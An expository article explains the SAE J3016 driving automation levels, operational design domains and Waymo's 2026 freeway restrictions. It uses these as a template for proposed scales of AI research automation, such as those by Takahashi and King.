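# SAE driving automation levels and operational design domains as a template for defining full automation of AI research

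## How the SAE standard divides driving between people and machines

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing AI: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code, and judging results. *Full* automation is harder to define. One AI system might write all the code while a person still picks the questions. Another might run experiments alone for a week and then need a person to step in when a run fails. Whether either case counts as full automation depends on the speaker's definition.

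Engineers and lawmakers had the same trouble with the word "self-driving". People have used it for a car with no driver, a car whose occupant is not doing the driving, and a car in which a machine does any part of the driving, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts, wrote the document, usually known as J3016, to replace such words with exact terms. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

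SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019) describes the standard as the industry's most-cited reference for what automated vehicles can do. That is the publisher's own estimate, but the US Department of Transportation also uses the levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* reported. Familiarity is one reason to start from driving when grading other kinds of automation, but a better reason is that SAE's method could apply to many kinds of work. SAE's committee asks which parts of the job the machine does, which parts remain for a person, who steps in when something goes wrong, and under what conditions the arrangement holds.

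### What counts as driving

To define driving, the SAE committee adopted three layers from a 1985 paper on driver behaviour by J. A. Michon. The strategic layer is trip planning, which covers whether, when and where to go, and by what route. The tactical layer is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes deciding whether to overtake, choosing a speed and checking the mirrors. The operational layer consists of split-second reactions, such as the tiny steering and braking corrections that keep a car in its lane.

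SAE's levels concern only the tactical and operational layers. Together these make up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of driving in traffic. It has six subtasks:

1. steering (operational);
2. speeding up and slowing down (operational);
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond to them (operational and tactical);
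4. carrying out the response (operational and tactical);
5. planning manoeuvres (tactical);
6. making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals and gestures (tactical).

The third and fourth subtasks are so important to the scheme that SAE gives them a joint name, object and event detection and response, which means watching the road and responding to what happens there. In an interview with SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called this the tough part of the technical challenge. Her committee and SAE's graphic artists also could not find a correct way to draw it in the public chart of the levels.

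The list excludes choosing the destination. SAE treats the timing of trips, the routes and the destinations as the user's decisions. A ride-hailing company may automate them, but this has no bearing on the level, and even Level 5 does not require a machine to decide where to go. AI research automation as defined above, by contrast, includes choosing questions, so the two schemes differ in what they count as part of the job.

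### When the system cannot go on

A system that drives well in ordinary conditions may be unable to cope when a sensor fails or the road changes, so SAE International treats the response to such events as a separate function, called the fallback. The fallback is needed when a failure in the system or elsewhere in the vehicle stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. It is also needed when the vehicle is outside the operational design domain, the conditions (road types, weather, time of day and so on) under which the maker designed the system to work. A person performing the fallback may simply resume driving, but a system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. SAE's simplest example is the mid-journey failure of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver, who was already steering, then takes over control of the speed as well.

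SAE calls the safe stop the *minimal risk condition* and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a driverless vehicle serving a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, steers to the shoulder, parks, and summons emergency assistance. Depending on what has failed and where, a vehicle may instead stop in its own lane or return to the depot.

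At Level 3 the system drives, but a person has to be available for the fallback. The system alerts that person by issuing a *request to intervene*. SAE describes a case in which a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds so that the person can take over in an orderly way. A Level 4 system on a freeway may also prompt the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel before the freeway ends. SAE does not count that prompt as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the person responding. If the person is asleep, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself.

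At Level 3, SAE requires a *fallback-ready user*, who must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to requests to intervene and to failures that are evident without a request. In SAE's example of an evident failure, a tyre bursts, and the user feels the car pull to the left and steers it onto the shoulder, whether or not an alert has sounded. SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of the left side mirror. Being receptive is less demanding than monitoring. SAE compares it to becoming aware of a fire alarm when it rings, which people do without having monitored the alarm.

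### The six levels and the questions behind them

The table below summarizes the levels using these terms. "System" here means the hardware and software that automate the driving, not the rest of the vehicle.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who performs the fallback | Is the domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
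| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International describes Levels 1 and 2 as driver support because the driver must still watch the road and respond to events. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged, and SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels. In *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, the rule is that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

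A feature's place in the table depends on the answers to five yes/no questions. The maker answers them based on what it designed the feature to do, because no set of road tests could determine the answers.

1. Does the system steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, the feature is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, Level 2.
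4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, Level 3.
5. Is it limited to an operational design domain? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

The word "sustained" in the first question excludes both automatic emergency braking and conventional cruise control, so SAE classifies them as Level 0. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car without the driver's help, but it acts only briefly in a dangerous situation, without changing the driver's job afterward. Conventional cruise control can run for hours, but it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car.

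The answer to the third question is yes only if the feature does all of the detecting and responding. Level 1 and Level 2 features must detect some things to keep a lane or a distance, but there are events they cannot recognise or respond to, so the driver has to handle those. A driver who fails to do this does not raise the feature's level, because the standard assigns roles according to the feature's design. Someone who stops watching the road with the cruise control on is still the driver, but is driving badly.

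The fourth question is just as strict. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when the road has a clear shoulder. In the interview with SAE International, Wendling gives the example of such a system failing on a bridge with no shoulder. Because the system cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition in every such case, it remains at Level 3. The levels are mutually exclusive, so a system that relies on a person for the fallback even occasionally is classified as relying on one.

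Levels 4 and 5 differ only in that Level 4 is limited to a particular domain. In both, the system drives and performs its own fallback, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions* usefully distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by why a person may have to drive. At Level 3, a person may have to drive, when prompted, to keep the trip safe. At Level 4, a person may have to drive to reach the destination, but safety does not depend on it.

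### One car, one trip

In SAE's scheme, a level applies to a feature only while someone is using it, not to the whole car, although people often speak of "a Level 3 car". SAE International gives the example of a single vehicle that offers adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway driving assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

A commuter backs out of her drive at Level 0, with no automation engaged. On the main road, she switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system that handles her speed while she steers and watches the road. On the freeway, she engages highway assistance, which handles both speed and steering. At Level 2, she is still the driver and must keep her attention on the road.

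When the traffic thickens, she engages the traffic jam feature. The car is now operating at Level 3, and her role changes from driver to fallback-ready user. She may stop watching the road but must stay awake, because the feature could issue a request to intervene at any time. It issues one when the jam clears, since free-flowing traffic is outside its operational design domain, and she takes the wheel and is a driver again. If she had not responded, the vehicle might have come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lamps on. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, outside the levels, so it does not make the feature Level 4.

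She drives off the freeway herself, which puts the car back at Level 0. Outside the car park, she gets out and sends the car to find a space, which it does at Level 4. SAE now calls her a dispatcher rather than a passenger, because she is no longer in the car.

The division of work between the commuter and the system changed five or six times in one trip, though much of the hardware and software may have stayed the same. A single level for the car would not have shown those changes. The one exception is a vehicle built only for an automated driving system, with no provision for ordinary human driving. In that case, SAE accepts that the level of the feature and the level of the vehicle are in effect the same.

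### Where the standard came from

In 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a set of driving automation levels in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's task force largely adopted these levels, defined terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition," and added one level that BASt had not described, Level 5 (full driving automation).

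SAE International published the first version of the standard in January 2014 as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*. Bryant Walker Smith, who sat on the committee that wrote it, announced it in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* as a 12-page report centred on the six levels. The committee focused on the upper end of the scale and defined only the top three levels in detail.

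SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a revision published in September of that year, kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the levels. It clarified how Levels 0 to 2 differ and added vocabulary. The most important new term was "operational design domain". The 2014 version had used the term "driving modes" for situations such as high-speed cruising or a low-speed traffic jam, but the committee later judged that term too imprecise because it left out many of the conditions on which a system depends. A further revision, published under the same title in June 2018, added terms, corrected a few errors and expanded the explanations of points that readers had often misunderstood.

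SAE tightened some definitions between editions. The 2016 edition defined a minimal risk condition as any condition to which a user or system might bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. The 2021 edition defined it as a stable, stopped condition, so a vehicle still moving at reduced speed has not reached one.

SAE developed the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a technically equivalent text as ISO 22736. The two bodies had formed a working group in 2018, with representatives from nine countries. Wendling told SAE International that ISO wanted the whole industry to use the same terms, and that the group removed a fair amount of North American jargon. She said one of the hardest issues was how to treat people who help a vehicle from a distance. Her example is a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which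 it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle's level depends on who does the driving, even though the path is the same. If a person in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is at Level 4.

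By then the standard had grown from 12 pages to 41. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces this growth over the standard's first ten years. According to the paper, J3016 began with shared technical vocabulary, expanded to recognise the roles of people, and in its later versions covered fleets and remote assistance centres. Wendling said that "J3016 is a convention" and that it could be different.

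The 2021 text was still in force in September 2026, though a new edition is in preparation. The German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, records a successor project that began in August 2023, and iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* marks the 2021 ISO text as due for revision. Neither entry lists any changes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) separately covers trucks and buses of more than 10,000 pounds, and there too the level applies to whichever feature is engaged.

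## What the SAE standard means by full automation

SAE International uses the term "full driving automation" only for Level 5. Driving that is fully automated only within a stated set of conditions is Level 4. A driverless taxi designed for a single city is therefore at Level 4, even if it has no steering wheel and nobody on board ever has to drive. FAME's *Level 5* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated transport, likewise records the current consensus that Level 5 driving is unconditional, with no operational design domain.

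Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operational design domain, so the definition of full automation depends on what counts as a limit on that domain.

### The operational design domain

SAE International defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". Its open-ended list of conditions includes the type of road, weather, light, location, speed, time of day, and the presence or absence of lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along one prescribed route. A third is a freeway feature that needs slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks.

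The vehicle on the military base is designed to operate only on the base, in daylight and at 25 miles per hour or less. SAE insists that these limits define one domain, not three, because a feature works as designed only when all its conditions hold at once. A vehicle that is on the base at noon but travelling at 30 miles per hour is therefore outside its domain. Each added condition either shrinks the domain or leaves it unchanged, so a long list of conditions is usually a sign of a narrow domain rather than a versatile feature.

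The limits of a domain can depend on conditions that change from minute to minute, as well as on location. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving using its other sensors, a digital map and the car in front. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature issues a request to intervene. SAE does not count the short stretch as leaving the domain, and it leaves it to the system to determine when a change in conditions calls for the fallback. A system may also drive outside its domain briefly while it performs the fallback.

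Level 3 and Level 4 features must monitor and enforce these limits themselves. They must not engage outside the domain, and must detect when they are about to leave it. SAE does not require this at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on.

The manufacturer sets the domain, and often keeps it narrow because the technology cannot handle a wider one. Sometimes the limit is the vehicle itself, since a slow shuttle is unsuitable for freeways however good its software is. SAE adds in a footnote that the reasons may also be commercial, such as expected revenue or risk management, so a narrow domain does not prove that the technology is weak.

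### Two axes on one scale

How much of the driving a system does is independent of where it can do it, so a feature could combine almost any role with almost any domain. SAE International gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which a maker might design for high speeds only, low speeds only, or all speeds. In each case, the driver still steers and watches the road.

SAE nonetheless grades both roles and breadth of domain on a single scale, "for simplicity". Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 transfers some of the work from the person to the system. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. It transfers no work, since a passenger in a Level 4 car already has nothing to do.

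This merger leaves at least one kind of system without its own level. A system that could drive on every road and in all ordinary weather but still needed a person for the fallback would be classed as Level 3, because the question about the fallback settles the level before the question about the domain arises. Yet SAE's definition of Level 3 assumes a limited domain, so the level would not show that the system's domain was unlimited, which a buyer would surely want to know.

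For Levels 1 to 4, SAE requires an accurate description of a feature to give both its level and its operational design domain, a pair it calls a *usage specification*. Examples are "Level 3, in heavy traffic on designated freeways with controlled access" and "Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centres". *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the pair as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. The level specifies what people will have to do, and the domain specifies where and when they can rely on the feature.

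SAE describes domains in much less detail than roles because possible domains vary so widely. At Level 4 alone, they range from a car park to a high-speed freeway. SAE has a numbered scale for levels but not for domains, and readers who see only the level can easily misjudge how hard the engineering was.

SAE warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking of merit or technical sophistication, because a lower-level feature can be harder to build. Driverless people movers, for example, have run between airport terminals for decades, and SAE classes such vehicles as Level 4. They follow a fixed course, physical barriers keep everything else out of the way, and the enclosure protects them from the weather. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and in bad weather, is harder to build. The shuttle has to perform its own fallback, but it faces few hazards and can easily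 stop on its closed track. The Level 3 feature can hand over to a person, but until then it must deal with cyclists, rain, parked vans and other people's mistakes.

### The Level 5 benchmark

SAE International defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional (i.e., not ODD-specific) performance" of the dynamic driving task and the fallback, where ODD stands for operational design domain. "Unconditional" means that the system can drive on-road anywhere in its region of the world, under all road conditions in which "a typically skilled human driver" could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. Its maker may not design it to be restricted by weather, time of day or place.

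The benchmark is an ordinary driver, so the system does not have to match a rally driver or a professional who drives on ice. The word "reasonably" excludes journeys that an ordinary driver might survive but should not attempt. "On-road" means roads open to the public, along with parking areas and private campuses that admit the public, so a system can be at Level 5 without being able to drive off-road. The benchmark is also regional. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that can use all mapped roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate. The user only has to enter a destination.

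The comparison with a human driver concerns where and when the system can drive, not how safely it drives. SAE sets no maximum crash rate for any level, including Level 5. The new edition of J3016, dated September 2026, includes a note that the document is not a safety standard.

That edition also replaces the short names of the levels with longer descriptions. Level 4 becomes automated driving "under defined conditions", in which nobody has to drive to keep the risk down. Level 5 extends to every condition that a human driver could handle, and nobody has to drive at all. SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions. Still, they state the difference in domain, which readers had to guess from the old names, "high" and "full".

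A low-speed Level 4 service may be geofenced to a city centre, meaning that its software keeps the vehicle inside a mapped boundary. In the 2021 edition, SAE International says that calling such a service "full automation" or "fully automated" is "incorrect and should be avoided". SAE argues that Level 5 is the reverse of Level 0, with the system rather than a person doing all the driving wherever the car goes. The difference between Levels 4 and 5 matters most to someone who cannot drive. A blind person living in the city centre could use the Level 4 service to reach a shop inside the boundary but not to visit a relative in a village outside it. Only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can drive.

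A vehicle's controls do not indicate whether it is fully automated. A Level 5 car may keep its steering wheel and pedals for owners who like to drive, and a Level 4 campus shuttle may have neither. *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the occupant of a Level 4 vehicle without controls cannot reach some destinations at all. At Level 5, the occupant can reach any destination without driving.

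### What Level 5 does not require

SAE International qualifies the definition, making Level 5 less absolute than the word "unconditional" suggests. It lists a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions in which a Level 5 system may be unable to complete a trip. The system then performs the fallback, for example by pulling over, and waits for the conditions to clear. This follows from the benchmark, since a typically skilled driver could not reasonably carry on either.

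A vehicle that can drive on every road in the United States can still be Level 5 under the SAE standard if its maker has geofenced it to stop at the Canadian and Mexican borders. The reason for the geofence must be legal or commercial, not a limit on the technology. For example, the neighbouring country might ban Level 5 vehicles, or the maker might have no business case for expanding there. SAE makes this concession because the literal requirement might otherwise be impossible to meet.

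The same reasoning could apply to much more than national borders. Imagine a company whose system could drive anywhere in the country but operates in only one city because the others aren't profitable. SAE's footnote about commercial reasons suggests that the city is the system's operational design domain, which would make it Level 4. SAE's reasoning about borders suggests Level 5, because the technology doesn't confine the vehicle to the city. The 2021 text has no rule for deciding between the two. The most sensible test is probably what the engineers designed the system to do. If they designed and tested it only for the city, it is Level 4, whatever the motive, but the case for Level 5 is much better if they designed it for the whole country and the company just hasn't opened elsewhere.

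SAE's third qualification covers roads that a person could drive but the system cannot. A system designed to be Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot drive, because its level depends on how it was designed rather than how it performs.

Without this rule, hardly any system could be at Level 5, since one badly laid-out junction anywhere in a country would disqualify it. But the rule also makes it hard to say when a claim to Level 5 has failed. A failure on one steep gravel track is an isolated defect, but failures on every steep gravel track look like an undeclared limit on the vehicle's domain. SAE does not specify how many failures, or across what range of roads, amount to such a limit.

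### The people who remain at Levels 4 and 5

Full automation in SAE's sense covers the dynamic driving task and the fallback, but not everything people do to run a transport service. Several human roles remain at both Level 4 and Level 5.

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Passenger | Chooses to travel; may ask the system to stop or, in a car with controls, to hand over the driving |
| Dispatcher | Checks that the vehicle is ready, engages the system and places the vehicle in service |
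| Remote assistant | Advises a driverless vehicle that cannot work out how to continue |
| Other fleet staff | Authorise trips, answer customers, handle emergencies and breakdowns, deal with the police, maintain and repair vehicles |

The same person may do more than one of these jobs. SAE International also allows software to do part of a fleet's dispatching, and one dispatch may cover a whole day of pick-ups and drop-offs. None of these people drives or has to be ready to take over if something goes wrong. The system may delay handing control to a passenger who asks to drive. SAE's example is a Level 4 vehicle in a tight high-speed convoy, which may leave the convoy before handing over control because a human driver might not be able to keep such small gaps safely.

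Remote assistance challenges the idea of full automation more than any other role, because it exists for situations the system "cannot manage". SAE defines it as information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle in response to an event so the trip can continue. In one example, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and signals that it cannot get past. The assistant provides a new path, and the vehicle drives it. In another, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

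In both examples the vehicle does all the steering, braking and watching, and if no one answered, it would stay safely where it was. As with the double-parked car, the person gives instructions but does not steer. The person does judge what an object is or which way is open, which in everyday speech is a good part of driving, but SAE does not count it as driving.

SAE's definition does not limit how much help vehicles can get from human assistants. A fleet can be at Level 4 whether its cars request advice on every trip or once a year. The number of assistants a company needs per hundred vehicles would be a good indicator of how much human work remains, but it does not determine the level. Level 5 limits help at least indirectly, because a system that needed advice whenever it met roadworks could hardly match an ordinary driver, who gets past them without help.

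People may also drive these vehicles when the automated system is not driving. SAE describes a Level 4 campus delivery vehicle that has a failure and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard. The vehicle is still Level 4 because the system had already performed the fallback and did not rely on the remote driver for safety.

### Waymo's domain in 2026

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in the United States. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, classifies its cars as Level 4 because they drive without anyone at the wheel, but only within a limited domain, the areas that Waymo has opened. Remote staff give guidance when the driving software cannot determine how to proceed, which is compatible with Level 4 as long as the staff do not drive.

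Waymo's domain varied by area. In November 2026, Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), while Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Aguilar Prieto reported that the cars had used freeways in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Elsewhere, passengers could ride in a Level 4 car, but not on freeways.

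Within these limits, Waymo's safety figures are strong. The company compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes causing injury, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports an even wider gap for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the method calls for some qualification.

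Waymo produced that comparison itself, but an outside study also found that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examined about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. Waymo's figure of 82% comes from a different mileage and covers only crashes that caused injury, so the gap between the two percentages does not mean that either is wrong. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical of the study, arguing that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes. Carscoops, in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*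 (2026), singled out Austin as an exception, which shows that an average over a whole domain can hide differences within it.

The figures are good evidence that an automated system can drive more safely than people do inside a domain its maker has chosen. They are not evidence of progress to Level 5, however many miles they cover, because they include no roads outside Waymo's service area and cannot show how the cars would perform there. Level 5 requires a system to drive wherever an ordinary driver could, but it sets no crash rate. A worse record would therefore not disprove Level 5, and a Level 4 service with no crashes would still be at Level 4 if it could not leave the city.

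Waymo had much more trouble with construction zones. On 18 May 2026 its vehicles drove into active construction zones, after which the company faced restrictions and took corrective action. A June TechCrunch report, linked in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), describes a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo taxis to stop them entering highway construction zones. The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic.

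On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED quoted the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The order applied to both public rides and driverless testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported, and it will stand until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets, although the order did not apply there. Its cars could still use surface streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) noted.

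Waymo's service was at Level 4 both before and after 11 November, although some trips in Los Angeles became slower and others impractical. This change appeared in a description of where the cars could drive, but not in their level. One could argue that freeways remained in the operational design domain throughout, even though passengers could not use them, because California's order restricted the use of the cars and did not alter what Waymo's engineers had designed them to do. Waymo's decision to stop in other states is easier to classify, as it resembles the risk management that SAE accepts as a reason for narrowing a domain.

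The incursions also show why a system needs to recognise the edge of its domain. If Waymo had designed its freeway feature to exclude construction closures, the cars should have detected the closure and stopped safely or taken another route. If the design included closures, the cars should have got past correctly or asked a remote assistant for a path, as the vehicle does in SAE's example of unannounced roadworks. The cars failed in either case. SAE would not lower their level for this failure, so a Level 4 label does not guarantee that a system will always stay within its domain.

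The episode is more relevant to Level 5 than the crash statistics are. Ordinary drivers often meet roadworks and police traffic breaks and usually manage them, so a Level 5 system must handle both. SAE allows for a particular road that a system can't handle, but that allowance probably doesn't cover a kind of situation that recurs on freeways everywhere. Waymo could exclude such situations from its operational design domain and still run a Level 4 service, but a system that excluded them would not qualify as Level 5.

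## Proposals for levels of AI research automation

Engineers had scales for automation long before SAE published one for cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. The version that Eliot (2020) reprints in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. SAE's later scale has become a common model for other fields. Yang and colleagues adapted it to medical robots, Eliot to legal reasoning, and others to software agents and to science.

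"Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines levels of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. It grades systems by how well they perform, from emerging to superhuman, and by whether their skill is narrow or general. A separate scale covers autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. This scale applies to all kinds of work, so it does not identify which parts of research remain with people. The proposals for science and for AI development try to identify those parts.

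### The argument for borrowing the scheme

The usual statistics on AI research give little information about what people still do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging into its codebase in November 2026. Two companies could both report 90% even if engineers directed every change at one and nobody looked at the changes at the other, but they would be at different levels if the levels were defined by roles.

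*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for agents, AI systems that act on their own towards a goal, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same example agent, keeping its model, tools and surroundings constant, to show that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. SAE likewise assigns levels according to a driving feature's design.

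The other attraction of the SAE levels is the operational design domain, which Eliot argues lets people divide a field into the parts a machine can handle alone now and the parts that must wait. Without it, each level has to be all or nothing, which he calls a "take-it-or-leave-it conundrum" that made some earlier scales hard to accept. The counterpart for AI research would be a *research domain*, the stated conditions under which an AI research system is designed to work without help. A developer could then claim that its system fully automates the tuning of small models without implying that the system could invent a new kind of model.

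Supporters also want a vocabulary that lawmakers and forecasters can share. According to the TrustX framework, SAE's levels show how such a scale can "anchor regulation and industry practice". AI has no equivalent, and even "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that people use the word both for a program that calls a tool and for one that independently pursues a goal through many steps, though the two need different tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require AI companies to report automation levels or something similar.

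Forecasters tend to extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can finish, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI would like them to track how far AI has automated each part of the research job, using terms that every company shares.

Eliot also cites as support SAE's principle that the standard should be useful to engineering, law, the media and public discourse. He thinks this shows SAE foresaw that other fields would reuse the levels, but the committee more probably wanted lawyers and journalists to use them when talking about cars. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) gives a better argument for borrowing the levels. It accepts some criticism of them but argues that improving and adapting them makes more sense than starting from scratch. Because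 that paper is about vehicles, its argument applies to research only if the people adapting the scheme keep the parts that made it exact.

### Takahashi's seven levels

Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, conceived his scale at a 2020 workshop on AI scientists. In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, he credits SAE for the idea and focuses mainly on experimental science. He reasons that an automatic device becomes more valuable as it needs less frequent and less direct instruction, so he sorts systems by what people must still supply.

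| Level | What the machine does | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates as instructed | The program |
| 1 | Searches for a solution inside a closed system, such as a game of Go | The search space and a way to score solutions |
| 2 | Searches by experiment, where only a trial reveals the score | The range to search and a way to score solutions |
| 3 | Forms and tests hypotheses of a fixed kind | The form of the model, a way to build the first one, and a measure of useful information |
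| 4 | Forms hypotheses of any kind, and may propose new instruments to test them | The subject and a measure of useful information |
| 5 | Plans and carries out the research | The purpose |
| 6 | Chooses the purpose as well | Nothing |

Takahashi illustrates the middle levels with examples of laboratory robots. He assigns Level 2 to a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. It ran 700 experiments in seven days, about a thousand times as fast as a human scientist could. A RIKEN group used a humanoid robot to look for the best way to turn stem cells into retinal cells. Its software picked about 150 conditions to try from some 300 million combinations, and the work took months instead of the years a skilled specialist would have needed. In both cases, people had already decided what to look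 for and how to score it.

A yeast laboratory that Ross King and colleagues described in 2019 reached Level 3. Its software found the most uncertain part of a model of the yeast cell, had a robot disable the relevant gene, and used the result to improve the model. But programmers had fixed the kind of model the software could build, and the robot could disable only certain genes. Takahashi illustrates Level 4 with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers could not explain the orbit of Uranus with the planets they knew, so they added an unseen planet to the model and looked for it.

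Takahashi chose the middle levels as a roadmap for the technology and admits that their number and order are partly arbitrary. SAE's levels come from five yes/no questions about a fixed job, whereas Takahashi orders his by how hard he thinks each ability is to build, so a new technique could make a higher-level ability possible before a lower-level one. He places testing any hypothesis that a person proposes at Level 5, above inventing hypotheses at Levels 3 and 4, and acknowledges that most people would expect the reverse.

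### King's six levels

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes a single scale for all of science, numbered 0 to 5 and based on how much people intervene. King built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them, and describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

At Level 0, AI is an ordinary tool that performs only the calculations and searches people request. At Level 1, it carries out one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At Level 2, it links several tasks together, but people still intervene repeatedly. Level 3 is closed-loop autonomy, in which the system selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model, within a question and a set of possible experiments that people have defined. At Level 4, it runs a research programme in a "broad human-defined domain" and forms its own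 subsidiary questions, while people set the main goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At Level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods "without human intervention in the discovery process".

King's and Takahashi's scales assign different levels to similar machines. King describes a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined experimental domain, which matches his Level 3. The Liverpool robot did the same, but Takahashi puts it at Level 2. King's levels depend on whether a person has to intervene, and Takahashi's on whether the machine forms hypotheses. The robot ran without human intervention but only searched for a good recipe.

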